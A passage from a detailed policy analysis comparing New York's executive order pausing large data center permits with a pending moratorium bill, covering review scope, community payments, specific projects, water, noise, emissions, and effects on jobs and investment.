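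In this respect, the order is closer to S9144, the earlier moratorium bill, than to the bill that passed. Under the passed bill, permits could resume six months before the final report is due. The order avoids that gap, but it doesn't require agencies to adopt new rules before the pause ends.

In mid-September, the PSC released a draft scope, the plan for what the review will study. It also issued a positive declaration, a formal finding that the action under review could significantly harm the environment. That finding requires an impact statement but doesn't approve or reject any project. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) on FingerLakes1.com, the draft lists effects on groundwater, floodplains, wildlife, farmland, historic sites, traffic, noise, odor, lighting and public health. DPS would also have to compare alternatives, including keeping the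 current rules.

The PSC gave the public until October 20 to comment. Four days before that deadline, Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a comment period of 120 days in total and five public hearings, the same minimums that the bill sets for DEC's report. Krueger said that if you asked average New Yorkers whether they knew they could comment, "they'll look at you like you have three heads", according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The legislators seem to have won about two more weeks, since *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, by the environmental group NRDC, gave the deadline as November 4. A 120-day period would have lasted until the middle of January.

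State rules let people raise an issue later if it is missing from the final scope, including in comments on the draft statement, but DPS would be under less pressure to investigate it properly. Krueger's office slightly overstated the limit when it said that the review can't cover such issues.

NRDC objects that the plan is much too narrow and leaves out the effects of building and running data centers. FingerLakes1.com describes the draft as covering both. They probably disagree about what the PSC has defined as the action under review. Krueger says the document's subject is "Large Load Interconnection". If the action is a change in the rules for connecting large users, DPS could list noise and water as topics but study them only as far as the new rules would affect them. NRDC wants the definition to include the data centers themselves and the state permits that govern them.

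DPS has a little over eight months from the November deadline to finish by July 14. In that time, the PSC has to accept a final scope, and DPS has to write a draft statement, take comments, hold a hearing, and publish the final statement and findings. This is possible, but a statewide review of a new industry could easily take longer. Every extra month of study extends the pause, so the lawmakers' request for more time would probably have made the pause longer.

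### A million dollars per megawatt

The most concrete result of the order so far is the Community Investment Framework, guidance for towns negotiating with data center companies. The order gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to write it. The agency published an outline on the day of the order and the final version on September 15, three days after the deadline.

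The framework recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million per megawatt of a data center's demand, according to Ward's Reuters report, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (2026). For the 138-megawatt project in Lansing, that would be $138 million. At the rate of Oregon's surcharge, the project would take more than 11 years to pay that much. The law firm Hodgson Russ tells its clients in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) that the amounts are much higher than host communities typically get.

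A town could spend the money on almost any local need, including child care, housing, libraries, roads, fire stations and schools. The outline also included commitments on noise and landscaping, standards for wages and local hiring, public reporting, and a model agreement between a developer and a town. The final version advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for a company abandoning its site (Morales, 2026, *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*).

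Morales says the total could exceed $9 billion, which is about what the rate would yield if developers built all 9,682 megawatts of data centers that Gonzalez counted in the queue. The 1,700 megawatts that NYISO expects by 2036 would yield $1.7 billion.

But the framework is voluntary (*New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt*, 2026). A town can ask for the money, and its main leverage is the power to refuse zoning or site approval. A town that badly wants the tax revenue might settle for much less. The bill would make payments compulsory but let the PSC set the amount, which could be higher or lower than $1 million per megawatt.

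### What the order asks of the utilities and regulators

DPS must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers would pay into it up front to finance grid improvements, support new clean energy and insure other customers against *stranded assets*, such as a substation built for a data center that never opens. DPS must consider requiring data centers to pay for new power plants or batteries dedicated to their own use, and to take part in demand response, which means using less when the grid is short of power.

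The fund could protect customers better than the bill in one way. As an insurance pool, it would spread the cost of a canceled project across the whole industry before the loss occurred, whereas the bill allows but doesn't require the PSC to demand guarantees. However, the order only requires DPS to consider the fund. The PSC's case on large loads had produced no new charges for data centers by early December, so the fund apparently remains a proposal.

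Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that DPS also had 60 days to start a proceeding on data centers' effects. It is using the case that the PSC opened in February, and the draft scope came out there about a week after the 60 days were up. Two other tasks had deadlines in the fall:

- DPS had until September 12 to form a working group on connecting data centers to the grid and deciding who pays for the upgrades.
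- The companies that own New York's transmission lines had until October 12 to review how they study a data center's effect on the grid, and to report on it. Federal regulators had ordered a similar review in June, so the companies may be answering the same questions twice.

DEC has until July 2027 to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need to change for large users such as data centers. So the pause could end at about the time DEC first recommends new rules, and well before any take effect.

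### Side by side

| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pause starts | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals on hold | Discretionary DEC permits | All new DEC approvals, including registrations |
| Projects that can continue | Application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction begun by the day Hochul signs |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, medical care, education, research | The same uses, according to DLA Piper; the printed text lists only research that a public institution controls |
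| Neighboring buildings | Count together on contiguous sites | Count together on the "same site" with a common owner |
| End of the pause | When DPS finishes its review | One year after signing |
| State study | Generic environmental impact statement | Freestanding report, due in 18 months |
| Grid costs | DPS considers a fund | The PSC must create a separate rate class |
| Host communities | Voluntary, at least $1 million per MW | Compulsory, with the PSC setting the amount |
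| Renewable power | DPS considers contributions | Binding shares from 5 MW |
| Construction wages | Guidance for local negotiations | Binding rules from 5 MW |
| Town and county approvals | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### Five projects under both measures

This table shows the differences for specific projects. Every project except the last needs at least one discretionary permit from DEC, and none has an exempt use.

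| Project | Order | Bill, if signed |
|---|---|---|
| New 30 MW site | Can get permits | Paused |
| New 60 MW site, application complete before July 14, construction not begun | Can get permits | Paused |
| New 60 MW site, construction begun, application for another permit incomplete | Paused | Can get permits after a hearing |
| 60 MW expansion of a 40 MW data center | Paused | Unclear |
| New 100 MW site that needs only local approvals | Can go ahead | Can go ahead |

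The bill's supporters most often cite the 30-megawatt site, which could use as much electricity as 30,000 homes and isn't affected by the order. A company could also shrink a 60-megawatt plan to 49 megawatts to get a permit now, though the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that such a project could still be subject to the 20-megawatt threshold later.

It's hard to know how many projects fall between the two thresholds. The data centers in NYISO's queue average 346 megawatts, so projects above both thresholds probably account for nearly all the electricity requested there. Ten 30-megawatt sites would together use less than one average project in the queue, though each could still affect the people living next to it. But a 30-megawatt site on a local line doesn't have to join the queue, so there could be many more than the queue shows.

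The 60-megawatt site with a complete application may avoid both the order and the bill. DEC normally has 90 days to decide on a complete application for a major project if it doesn't hold a hearing. If the application was complete in early July, the developer could have had its permit by October. It could then also qualify for the bill's exemption by starting construction before Hochul signed the bill.

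The order is stricter than the bill for a developer that has broken ground but is still waiting for a permit. The order has no exemption for construction, as DLA Piper points out, so DEC has to hold the incomplete application. Under the bill, the developer could get new permits during the pause after holding the required public hearing and waiting three months.

The order is also clearer about expansions because its text names them. Under the bill, the owner of the 40-megawatt data center could ask DEC to modify its existing permits, which the bill allows, or argue that it commenced construction years ago. If DEC rejected both, it couldn't issue new permits for the expansion during the year. The bill would still require the owner to fund local benefits because the expansion exceeds 20 megawatts.

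Neither pause would stop a 100-megawatt site that needs no approval from the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), because both pauses work only through DEC. Few such sites exist, since almost any large project on open land needs coverage under a DEC stormwater permit. If stormwater coverage is the only state approval a site needs, the order allows the project, but the bill would probably block it. The bill's rules on rates, renewable power, wages and host communities would apply whether or not the site needs DEC approval.

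The order may also be stricter about clusters of smaller buildings. Its definition of a data center, as Davis Polk sets it out, doesn't require common ownership, so the four unrelated 19-megawatt neighboring buildings that would fall outside the bill's pause could count as a single 76-megawatt data center.

### Why Hochul chose an order

In late May, Hochul was still unsure about pausing data centers statewide. She told reporters, "It's not a statewide approach necessarily," and said she was studying the idea closely (Bloomberg Government, *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*). When she signed the order in July, she said that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, less water or more noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

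The governor's staff said she used an order because it was the fastest way to act and the bill was complicated. Speed alone is a weak explanation, since she could have asked the Legislature for the bill and signed it in July, starting its pause that day. The bill's complexity probably mattered more, because signing it would also have committed the state to the new rate classes, renewable requirements and labor rules before her office had negotiated any changes.

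Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers have compared the order with Hochul's handling of congestion pricing, the toll for driving into Manhattan's business district. She halted the toll in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start, and revived it that November at $9 instead of $15. In both cases she used her own powers to put a milder version of the Legislature's policy into effect. But congestion pricing was already law when she delayed it, while the data center bill has no legal force until she signs it.

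### The complaint that the moratorium is too weak

The headline of Dalban's December 2 article reports lawmakers' view that the state's moratorium "doesn't go far enough". The lawmakers are criticizing the governor's order, not the bill. The order is the only statewide moratorium in force, and the article describes a campaign for Hochul to sign the bill.

In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles welcomed the order as "a step in the right direction" but listed ways she thinks it falls short. Some of her points are stronger than others.

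She argues that data centers below 50 megawatts can still cause significant economic and environmental harm. This is true for a site's neighbors and the local water supply, but less so for the statewide grid. Gonzalez made the same comparison of thresholds in August, when she urged Hochul to sign the bill (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

Kelles also objected that the order's review was narrower than the bill's, which would cover electronic waste, farmland and public health. The PSC has since addressed part of this objection by listing farmland and public health in its September draft. She was encouraged that the order's pause would last until the review was complete, which her own bill doesn't provide for.

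Her strongest point, on costs, is that the order directs DPS to consider ways of protecting customers, while the bill would require separate rates for electricity, drinking water and wastewater. DPS could consider the Grid Acceleration Fund, decide against it, and still comply with the order. She makes a similar case for the bill's rules on host communities, sustainability and labor, which the order leaves to negotiation or further study.

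Over the summer, Hochul mainly responded by pointing to what the order had already done. In late July she was promoting it while legislators pressed for a role (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). Her staff also said talks on the bill would continue, so she has not presented the order as a complete substitute for the bill. By December 4, Earthjustice was applauding her for indicating that she would sign it.

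### Which would last longer

Hochul or any later governor can amend or withdraw the order at any time by signing another one, without a vote or hearing. If DPS fell behind and developers complained, Hochul could end the pause before the review was finished or raise the threshold to 100 megawatts.

Once the bill became law, changing it would take a vote of both houses and the governor's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A governor could still weaken it by giving DEC or the PSC too few staff or by interpreting its vague terms loosely, but couldn't cancel the rate class or the 90% renewable requirement without the legislature.

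An executive order can direct state agencies to use powers they already have, but it can't impose new duties on private companies without statutory authority. Hochul also couldn't repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers herself, so on the day she signed the order, she said she would seek legislation to do it.

The bill's pause would be temporary, and the order's pause could outlast it if DPS runs late. Some results of the order could also remain even if it is withdrawn. If the PSC adopts a rate class or a grid fund in its existing case, that decision will rest on the commission's own legal powers and stay in force until the commission or a court changes it. Agencies could also still use the environmental review, once finished, when judging later projects.

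The bill's permanence would make its mistakes harder to fix than those in the executive order. Hochul could quickly amend a badly drafted exemption in her order, but the Legislature would have to pass another law to define the bill's term "same site" or add the missing waiver for imported steel.

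## Why do upstate residents and environmental groups want the bill signed?

Many of the residents campaigning for the bill live near proposed sites for very large data centers and doubt that a town can control a project that size by itself. Environmental groups wanted a longer moratorium and see this one as the least the state should do. Supporters' worry about noise is reasonable, but their claims about water are weak for data centers that recirculate coolant. The bill would also help towns less than supporters suggest, because it wouldn't pause the towns' own reviews.

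### What attracts developers

Kelles told a rally that New York appeals to developers because of its cool climate, fresh water, available land and existing energy infrastructure, according to Yonkers Times. Most of this applies to upstate New York, the area north and west of New York City and its suburbs. Cool outdoor air can carry away a data center's heat for much of the year, which saves electricity and water.

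Old power plants are especially attractive because they already have high-voltage lines and industrial land. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin mining company, wants to build on the site of the former coal plant in Lansing. The company says the plant had a capacity of 300 megawatts, about what the data center would now draw. Lines that carried that much power out can probably carry a similar amount in, though the utility still has to study the connection.

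The company already runs a campus called Lake Mariner at another former coal plant, in Barker on Lake Ontario. The local grid gets 89% of its electricity from carbon-free sources, mainly Niagara Falls and nuclear plants, according to Data Center Richness' *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project*. But gas plants may still supply much of the extra power a new data center needs.

### Three proposed projects

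TeraWulf's 2025 application for the Lansing project, called Lake Hawkeye, put its power demand at 138 megawatts. The company now plans for up to about 300, more than twice as much, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). In November it replaced its plan for four buildings with a plan for one of about 332,000 square feet, which it says cuts the building area by 42%. It aims to submit updated plans and technical studies in February, and the project still needs an environmental review and other approvals.

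TeraWulf says Hochul's order won't stop the project, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, but the Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order would affect the project. At 300 megawatts, the project is six times the order's size threshold. TeraWulf could still be right if the smaller building avoids the wetlands and the site needs only stormwater coverage, which the order allows. The bill would probably block that coverage, and TeraWulf is unlikely to start construction before Hochul decides whether to sign it.

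Stream's project in the town of Alabama, in western New York, would have about 2 million square feet of buildings, six times the floor area of the new Lansing plan. It would almost certainly exceed both thresholds. The site borders the reservation of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, which has been fighting the project.

A potential project in East Fishkill, in Dutchess County, could reach 1,000 megawatts, according to the New Pine Plains Herald. That would be more than half of the 1,700 megawatts that NYISO expects from all new data centers in the state by 2036. The newspaper doesn't name a developer or a source of power or water, so the project may be at a very early stage. The town has approved a three-year moratorium on large data centers, which would probably outlast both state pauses.

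| Project | Size | Local position in early December | Under the order | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lansing (TeraWulf) | Up to about 300 MW | Board voted 3–2 for a ban; legal effect unresolved | Held if it needs a discretionary DEC permit | Probably held |
| Alabama (Stream) | About 2 million square feet | Town's draft findings favor the project | Held, unless its applications were complete by July 14 | Held, unless construction starts by signing |
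| East Fishkill | Up to 1,000 MW | Three-year town moratorium | Held if it needs a discretionary DEC permit | Probably held |

Other projects worry residents too. The organizers of the November 10 discussion in Rochester also named a proposal at Greenidge, on Seneca Lake, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push*. Senator Patricia Fahy has raised concerns about a proposed data center at Kenwood Commons in the Capital Region.

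### What a town board can handle

Harry Moran of Third Act Upstate New York, which supports a moratorium, said local governments often lack the "capacity and tools" to evaluate projects as large and complex as data centers (Food & Water Watch).

Hochul's order paused some state permits but not Lansing's review. Town officials warned that they could spend a lot of money and staff time on an application, only for the state to change its requirements, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). On September 29, the Town Board asked its attorney to draft a data center ban.

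Lansing's Planning Board, which reviews applications, was more confident. It told the Town Board on November 10 that it could review technically complex projects, but took no position on the ban (*Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026)). This counts against the claim that small towns can't review these projects at all. But towns must also enforce operating conditions over time, and Deputy Supervisor Joseph Wetmore doubted that Lansing could, citing noise, fuel storage and the demands on emergency services. "I do not want Lansing to become the test case for these new technologies," he said, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026).

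On November 18, Wetmore and two other members voted for the ban. The two who voted against it said they preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations, so none of the five argued for simply letting the project proceed.

The ban may still fail. Under state law, if the owners of at least 20% of the land affected by a zoning change sign a protest petition, the change needs votes from three-quarters of the board, which in Lansing would be four out of five. A TeraWulf representative delivered a petition and said its signers owned more than 20% of the land. The town was still checking the petition when the board voted, and the outcome was still uncertain on December 2.

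The residents' group FLX Strong calls the protest rule undemocratic in readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026). The rule is based on acreage, so a few large landowners can outweigh thousands of residents, though it also gives landowners some protection against suddenly losing their right to build.

TeraWulf argues that the town is changing the rules partway through. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, wrote to residents in October that the company had spent substantial time and money under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026). He also complained of misinformation and inadequate technical review. In November, a TeraWulf subsidiary alleged in court that the town had mishandled requests for public records and broken the state's open meetings law. The company has separately threatened to sue over the ban.

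The bill would give Lansing a guaranteed public hearing, more information and payments from the developer. But Lansing would still have to review the application before the state had settled its rules, which is the problem that led the town to consider a ban. A local moratorium like East Fishkill's addresses that problem more directly. Adding a pause on local reviews to the bill would help small towns, but it would also take away some of the local control that the bill's opponents want to protect.

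### How much water would they use?

A data center's water use depends mostly on its cooling system. An *evaporative* system removes heat by letting water evaporate, so it needs a constant supply. A *closed-loop* system recirculates the same fluid, which picks up heat from the computers and releases it through outdoor radiators with fans.

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 300-megawatt data center running at full power and cooled entirely this way would evaporate roughly 2.8 million gallons a day, as much as 9,000 households use.

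A closed loop needs far less water than evaporative cooling. At Lake Mariner, filling the loop takes about 350,000 gallons for each data hall, with little topping up afterward, according to Computer Weekly. The current buildings need nearly 1.4 million gallons in total, while a fully evaporative 300-megawatt site would use twice that every day. Lake Mariner still has the coal plant's old water intake, but TeraWulf says it doesn't use Lake Ontario for cooling.

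Environmental groups often don't make this distinction. NYPIRG (2026), a consumer and environmental group, refers generally to "huge amounts of water used for cooling." That fairly describes a large evaporative site but, according to the company, not Lake Mariner.

Lansing residents have good reason to be wary, because TeraWulf's estimate of its water use has changed. In its 2025 application, TeraWulf said it would use about 3,000 gallons a day. In April 2026, it told the Planning Board it might use up to 700,000 gallons on very hot days to spray mist that cools the equipment, according to FLX Strong. The water would have come from Cayuga Lake through a public supplier, Bolton Point. TeraWulf now proposes an air-cooled closed loop that wouldn't draw on the lake for "routine cooling". That wording doesn't clearly rule out misting during a heat wave, so the town should ask for a daily maximum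 in writing.

Even 700,000 gallons a day wouldn't noticeably lower a lake that holds trillions of gallons. The bigger concern would be whether the public supplier could treat and deliver that much water on days when its other customers use the most.

Cooling with air alone saves water, but it generally takes more electricity in hot weather, when New York's grid is under the most strain. Closed loops can also contain antifreeze and other additives, so a leak near the lake could still cause harm.

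### Noise from the fans

Air cooling also needs a lot of fans. Lake Mariner will eventually have 175 outdoor cooling units, each bigger than a double-decker bus, according to Computer Weekly.

Krueger has said that data centers produce "headache-inducing noise pollution for miles around". A rough calculation suggests this is exaggerated for a site like Lake Mariner, though neighbors could still have a serious problem. Suppose one cooling unit produces 60 decibels at 100 feet, about as loud as a conversation. Running 175 of them together adds 22 decibels. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the total would be:

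| Distance | Noise level |
|---|---|
| 100 feet | 82 decibels |
| 1 mile | 48 decibels |
| 3 miles | 38 decibels |

A quiet rural area at night might be around 30 decibels, so people a mile away could clearly hear the fans at 48 decibels. A steady hum can disturb sleep even at levels that people in a city wouldn't notice. Trees and barriers would reduce the noise, but wind or cool air over a lake could carry it farther.

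TeraWulf proposes to put its cooling equipment at ground level to limit noise. This should help, since barriers are easier to build around equipment on the ground than on a roof. But the building would stand on a hilltop, so sound could travel over the slopes below.

Measurements would be much better than this sort of estimate. TeraWulf could settle much of the argument by publishing nighttime noise readings from near homes around Lake Mariner. The study that the bill requires would include noise levels out to half a mile, which may not be far enough for a large site on a quiet lake.

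### Diesel generators

NY Renews (2026), a coalition of nearly 400 environmental, labor and community groups, says data centers sometimes emit more air pollution than entire cities. That could be true of a site that runs on its own gas turbines day and night, but it poorly describes one that takes its power from the grid and uses generators only as a backup.

TeraWulf's 2025 application listed no stationary source of air pollution. By April, according to FLX Strong, the company was planning six diesel generators of 2,500 kilowatts each. Together they could supply 15 megawatts, or 5% of the power for a 300-megawatt site, so they presumably wouldn't keep most of the computers running in a blackout. Backing up the whole site would take 120 generators of that size.

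Federal limits allow emergency diesel engines this large to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, the six generators would emit about 210 pounds an hour at full power, or 5 tons a year if the company tested each for 50 hours. That is far less than the old coal plant would have emitted, but neighbors could still breathe unhealthy air during a long outage. With 120 generators, the same testing would emit about 100 tons a year. Modern exhaust controls can cut nitrogen oxides by around 90%, so the state or the town could reduce this risk without stopping the project.

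### Farms and forests

Hochul met farmers and residents at Fishkill Farms on October 6, near the proposed Dutchess County project, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026).

Statewide, data center buildings would take up very little farmland. TeraWulf's 2025 plan would have disturbed 43 acres for 138 megawatts. At that rate, all 9,682 megawatts of data centers in NYISO's queue would need about 3,000 acres, or 0.05% of New York's roughly 6.5 million acres of farmland. The effect on one town could still be large, and some sites aren't farmland. FLX Strong objects that the Lansing project would clear more than 40 acres of forested hillside and increase runoff into Cayuga Lake. Its figures seem to come from the plan before the November redesign, which TeraWulf says needs less digging and grading.

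The bill's renewable electricity requirement could put more pressure on farmland than the data center buildings. From 2035, data centers would have to get two-thirds of their electricity from renewable sources. If 1,700 megawatts of data centers met this requirement entirely with new solar farms in New York, the panels would cover about 34,000 acres, more than 60 times the area of the data center sites. Companies could use less land by buying wind power, hydropower, or certificates from existing plants.

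### Groups that wanted three years

NYPIRG, NY Renews, Food & Water Watch and the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter campaigned for the original three-year moratorium. By June 1, more than 150 organizations had called for it to pass, up from about 100 in March, and nearly 500 small business owners had signed a letter supporting it.

These groups still supported the bill when the Legislature passed a one-year pause instead. NYPIRG called it "the very minimum that New Yorkers deserve" and urged Hochul to sign it. They probably value the bill's lasting rules on utility costs and renewable power more than two extra years of pause.

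The groups weigh the harms differently. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* emphasizes energy bills and new fossil fuel plants. It says New Yorkers are "already paying triple" what they paid for energy in previous years, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% rise in residential electric rates between 2020 and 2025 that Food & Water Watch cites. NY Renews is more concerned with rural and Indigenous communities, where it says companies have proposed many of the data centers.

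### What New Yorkers tell pollsters

Voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one in an August Siena University poll (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). In September, 63% said they wouldn't want a data center near their part of the state after the pause ends. NY Renews cites a similar finding that at least seven in ten Americans would oppose one near their home.

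These results are good evidence that New Yorkers like the idea of a pause, but weaker evidence that they support the bill. Siena asked about the governor's moratorium, and voters might feel differently about the bill's lower threshold or renewable power rules. The issue also isn't a priority for most people. In an October Quinnipiac University poll, 2% of likely voters named AI data centers as the most important issue in the race for governor, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living.

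## Would the bill drive jobs and investment out of New York?

The bill would probably send some data center projects to other states. But most of the jobs at stake are temporary construction jobs, and many are on projects that developers may never build. Over time, the permanent rules could deter more investment than the one-year pause, mainly because nobody yet knows how large the yearly charge for higher electricity prices would be. The effect on AI would be small, since New York has less than 3% of the country's data center load.

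### The case against the bill

The Niagara USA Chamber (2026), a local business group, made the relocation argument in a February letter to Hochul about the earlier three-year bill. It wrote that data centers are "highly mobile" and that when states introduce uncertainty, projects relocate rather than wait.

This is a serious worry for New York because electricity there is already expensive. Businesses in the state pay more for it than in all but one other place in North America, according to a report by the property firm JLL cited in Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). A developer delayed by a year can also lose its customer, because an AI company that needs computers running in 2028 will sign with a developer who can deliver them by then.

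Opponents also fear that a moratorium would discourage investors. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said it would suggest that "the state is closed for business", as Inside Climate News reported. Senator Mattera's prediction in the floor debate that one year would turn into several reflects the same concern. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, called a moratorium too broad and said towns that want a data center should be free to pursue one, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026).

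*S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, a memo from the Business Council of New York State, is the most detailed criticism of the bill itself. The Council calls the pause "delay for the sake of delay" because the state's report isn't due until after the pause ends. It also objects that the report would leave out the economic benefits of data centers, which New York's normal environmental reviews weigh. Both are good points. The bill requires the report to cover public subsidies but not jobs or tax revenue, so legislators would read about the drawbacks of data centers without an official estimate of their economic benefits to the state.

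Some of the memo's other objections are weaker:

- It describes a pause on "any state approval", but the bill stops only DEC's.
- It worries about projects that have their approvals but haven't started construction. The bill doesn't cancel permits, so a project that already has everything it needs from DEC could go ahead.
- It calculates that a 20-megawatt data center could need more than 500 acres of solar panels. The arithmetic is right for a site that generates all its own power, but the bill requires only as much on-site generation as is feasible.

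The Business Council has a stronger case about existing data centers. A 1-megawatt site would have two years to meet efficiency goals that have not been written yet, and could face expensive retrofits. The Council also says the wage rule would be the first of its kind in New York for private projects that get no public assistance.

### What the opponents would accept

Much of the opposition is to only part of the bill. The Business Council expects the PSC to adopt new rules for large users and says they could include financial guarantees and community benefit agreements, both of which are in the bill. The Niagara chamber is open to rules that protect other customers from grid costs.

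The unions' positions are even closer to the sponsors'. Gary LaBarbera, whose state Building and Construction Trades Council represents 200,000 workers, recognized the bill's "strong labor standards" but opposed the pause, according to Newsday (2026). Nadeau of the Pipe Trades took the same position and said his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers. In its letter *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, IBEW Local 43, an electrical workers' union in Central New York, asks the state to make data centers pay for their own infrastructure through rates and guarantees, which is roughly what section 3 of the bill does.

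The Capital Region Chamber (2026) published a joint memo of May 2026 in which 21 signatories oppose the three-year bill. Besides business groups, they include National Grid and owners of power plants, who would sell more electricity if more data centers opened. They argue that data centers are efficient, since their computing output rose 550% between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use rose only 6%. This argument is out of date, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centers' electricity use rose from 76 million megawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 million in 2023.

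Businesses don't all agree either. Some business organizations welcomed Hochul's order in July, according to the New York Building Congress' *NY Building Congress, Contractors Decry Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Small business owners who backed the three-year bill argued in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026) that data centers bring towns brief construction work and very few permanent jobs.

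### How many jobs?

When Hochul signed her order, Carlo Scissura, head of the New York Building Congress, a construction industry association, said "tens of thousands" of jobs were at stake. *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (Scissura, 2026) gives no source for the number.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its legislature's audit agency, JLARC, reported in 2024 that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction. Once open, it employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors.

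At that rate, the 28 data centers in Gonzalez's count would need 42,000 construction workers if developers built all of them and their workforces peaked at the same time. But the 1,700 megawatts that NYISO expects by 2036 equals only about five average projects from the queue, or 7,500 workers spread over a decade. Bigger buildings would need more people, and suppliers would add jobs, some in other states. Even so, "tens of thousands" is a fair description only if most of the queue gets built.

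The number of people who would lose work during the pause itself is even lower. Most of the large projects in the queue in May hadn't finished their grid studies, and some of the others were factories, so few data centers would have been ready to break ground in 2027 even without the bill. Workers on those few would still lose income, because an electrician who is idle in 2027 doesn't get that year's wages back when the job starts in 2028.

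On jobs, Gonzalez answered that the state invests in housing and that the bill would identify grid improvements, which would bring work later. But identifying an improvement doesn't pay for it, so her answer offers little to a pipefitter trained in data center cooling. IBEW Local 43 argues instead that data centers create the years of work on substations and power lines. The union is right that a 300-megawatt site needs a lot of electrical work. But New York has to replace old plants and reinforce its grid anyway, so some of that work doesn't depend on data centers.

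### What the public pays and gets back

Permanent jobs are a poor reason to subsidize a data center. New York Focus found that a $77 million subsidy for a data center near the New Jersey border had produced one permanent job, according to Inside Climate News. That case is extreme, but the same subsidy would still cost about $1.5 million per job at a data center with 50 employees, the typical staff in Virginia.

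The better argument for data centers is tax revenue, and the Niagara chamber makes it. Data centers provide as much as 31% of local revenue in one Virginia county. New York towns shouldn't expect anything similar, because Virginia's counties tax the computers as well as the buildings. New York's property tax covers only land and buildings, and chips are most of the cost of an AI data center. Local development agencies also often grant large discounts on the property tax.

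A town could still gain from a data center. A building worth hundreds of millions of dollars would greatly expand the tax base of a place like Lansing without adding children to its schools. How much the town gains depends mostly on the deal it negotiates.

### Do developers leave, wait or shrink their projects?

The Niagara chamber's letter contains some evidence against its own claim that data centers are highly mobile. According to the letter, Yahoo built in Lockport because of the cool air, wind and cheap hydropower. A developer can't move those advantages to Texas, or a former power plant and its high-voltage lines.

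The letter also praises Ohio and Maryland for refining their rules without "shutting the door", but AEP Ohio refused new data centers in central Ohio from March 2023 until regulators approved its new terms in July 2025. Within about seven months of lifting that pause, it had signed the 5,642 megawatts of contracts. So a great deal of demand remained after a pause more than twice as long as New York's, even with the strict financial terms that followed. New York's experience could differ, since central Ohio already had a large cluster of data centers and cheaper power, and companies with earlier agreements could keep building during the pause.

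Pauses abroad have had mixed results. Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality stopped approving data centers for about a year from July 2019, then reopened with limits on growth, and the area remained one of Europe's largest markets. Singapore is the best example for the bill's opponents. It stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until January 2022, and developers went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. Companies had little reason to wait for Singapore, because the pause lasted about three years and the first round afterward allocated only about 80 megawatts. New Jersey and Pennsylvania could draw developers from New York in the same way if the pause dragged on or the rules after it were unworkable.

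Hochul's order has been in force for less than five months, which is too short to measure its effect on investment. One case suggests that at least some developers will wait rather than leave New York. TeraWulf redesigned its Lansing project in November, four months into the pause, and plans to submit new studies in February.

Other developers may shrink their projects to fit under a threshold, as Davis Polk suggested some clients consider, or start building sooner. IBEW Local 43 warns that a moratorium encourages companies to rush construction before it starts. The bill gives them a good reason to, because it exempts projects that break ground by the day of signing. But developers who want to start quickly may not be able to. In June, Mark Masse, who runs the Genesee County agency behind the industrial park in the town of Alabama, said Stream's project could have "shovels in the ground in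 a matter of weeks" once it had local approvals, according to King (2026), in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*. Six months later, the town's findings were apparently still in draft.

### One year's delay or twenty years of rules

As a rough example, suppose the building for a 100-megawatt AI data center costs $1 billion, the chips cost $3 billion and last five years, and the developer expects profits with a present value of $500 million.

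| Cost | Rough size | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay, customer waits | $45 million, once | Money a year later is worth 10% less |
| A year's delay, customer leaves | Up to $500 million, once | The developer finds no other customer |
| Construction wages | $30 million, once | Labor costs $300 million and the rule adds 10% |
| Community benefits | $100 million, once | The PSC adopts the state's voluntary rate of $1 million per megawatt |
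| Renewable certificates | $6 million a year from 2030, $16 million from 2040 | $25 per certificate |
| Yearly price adjustment | $40 million a year | The earlier invented example of a capacity shortage |

These figures are guesses, and the wage figure could be close to zero for a developer who would have hired union contractors anyway. But they show that the pause gets too much attention. If the customer waits, a year's delay costs about as much as one year of the price adjustment, which could continue for as long as the data center runs.

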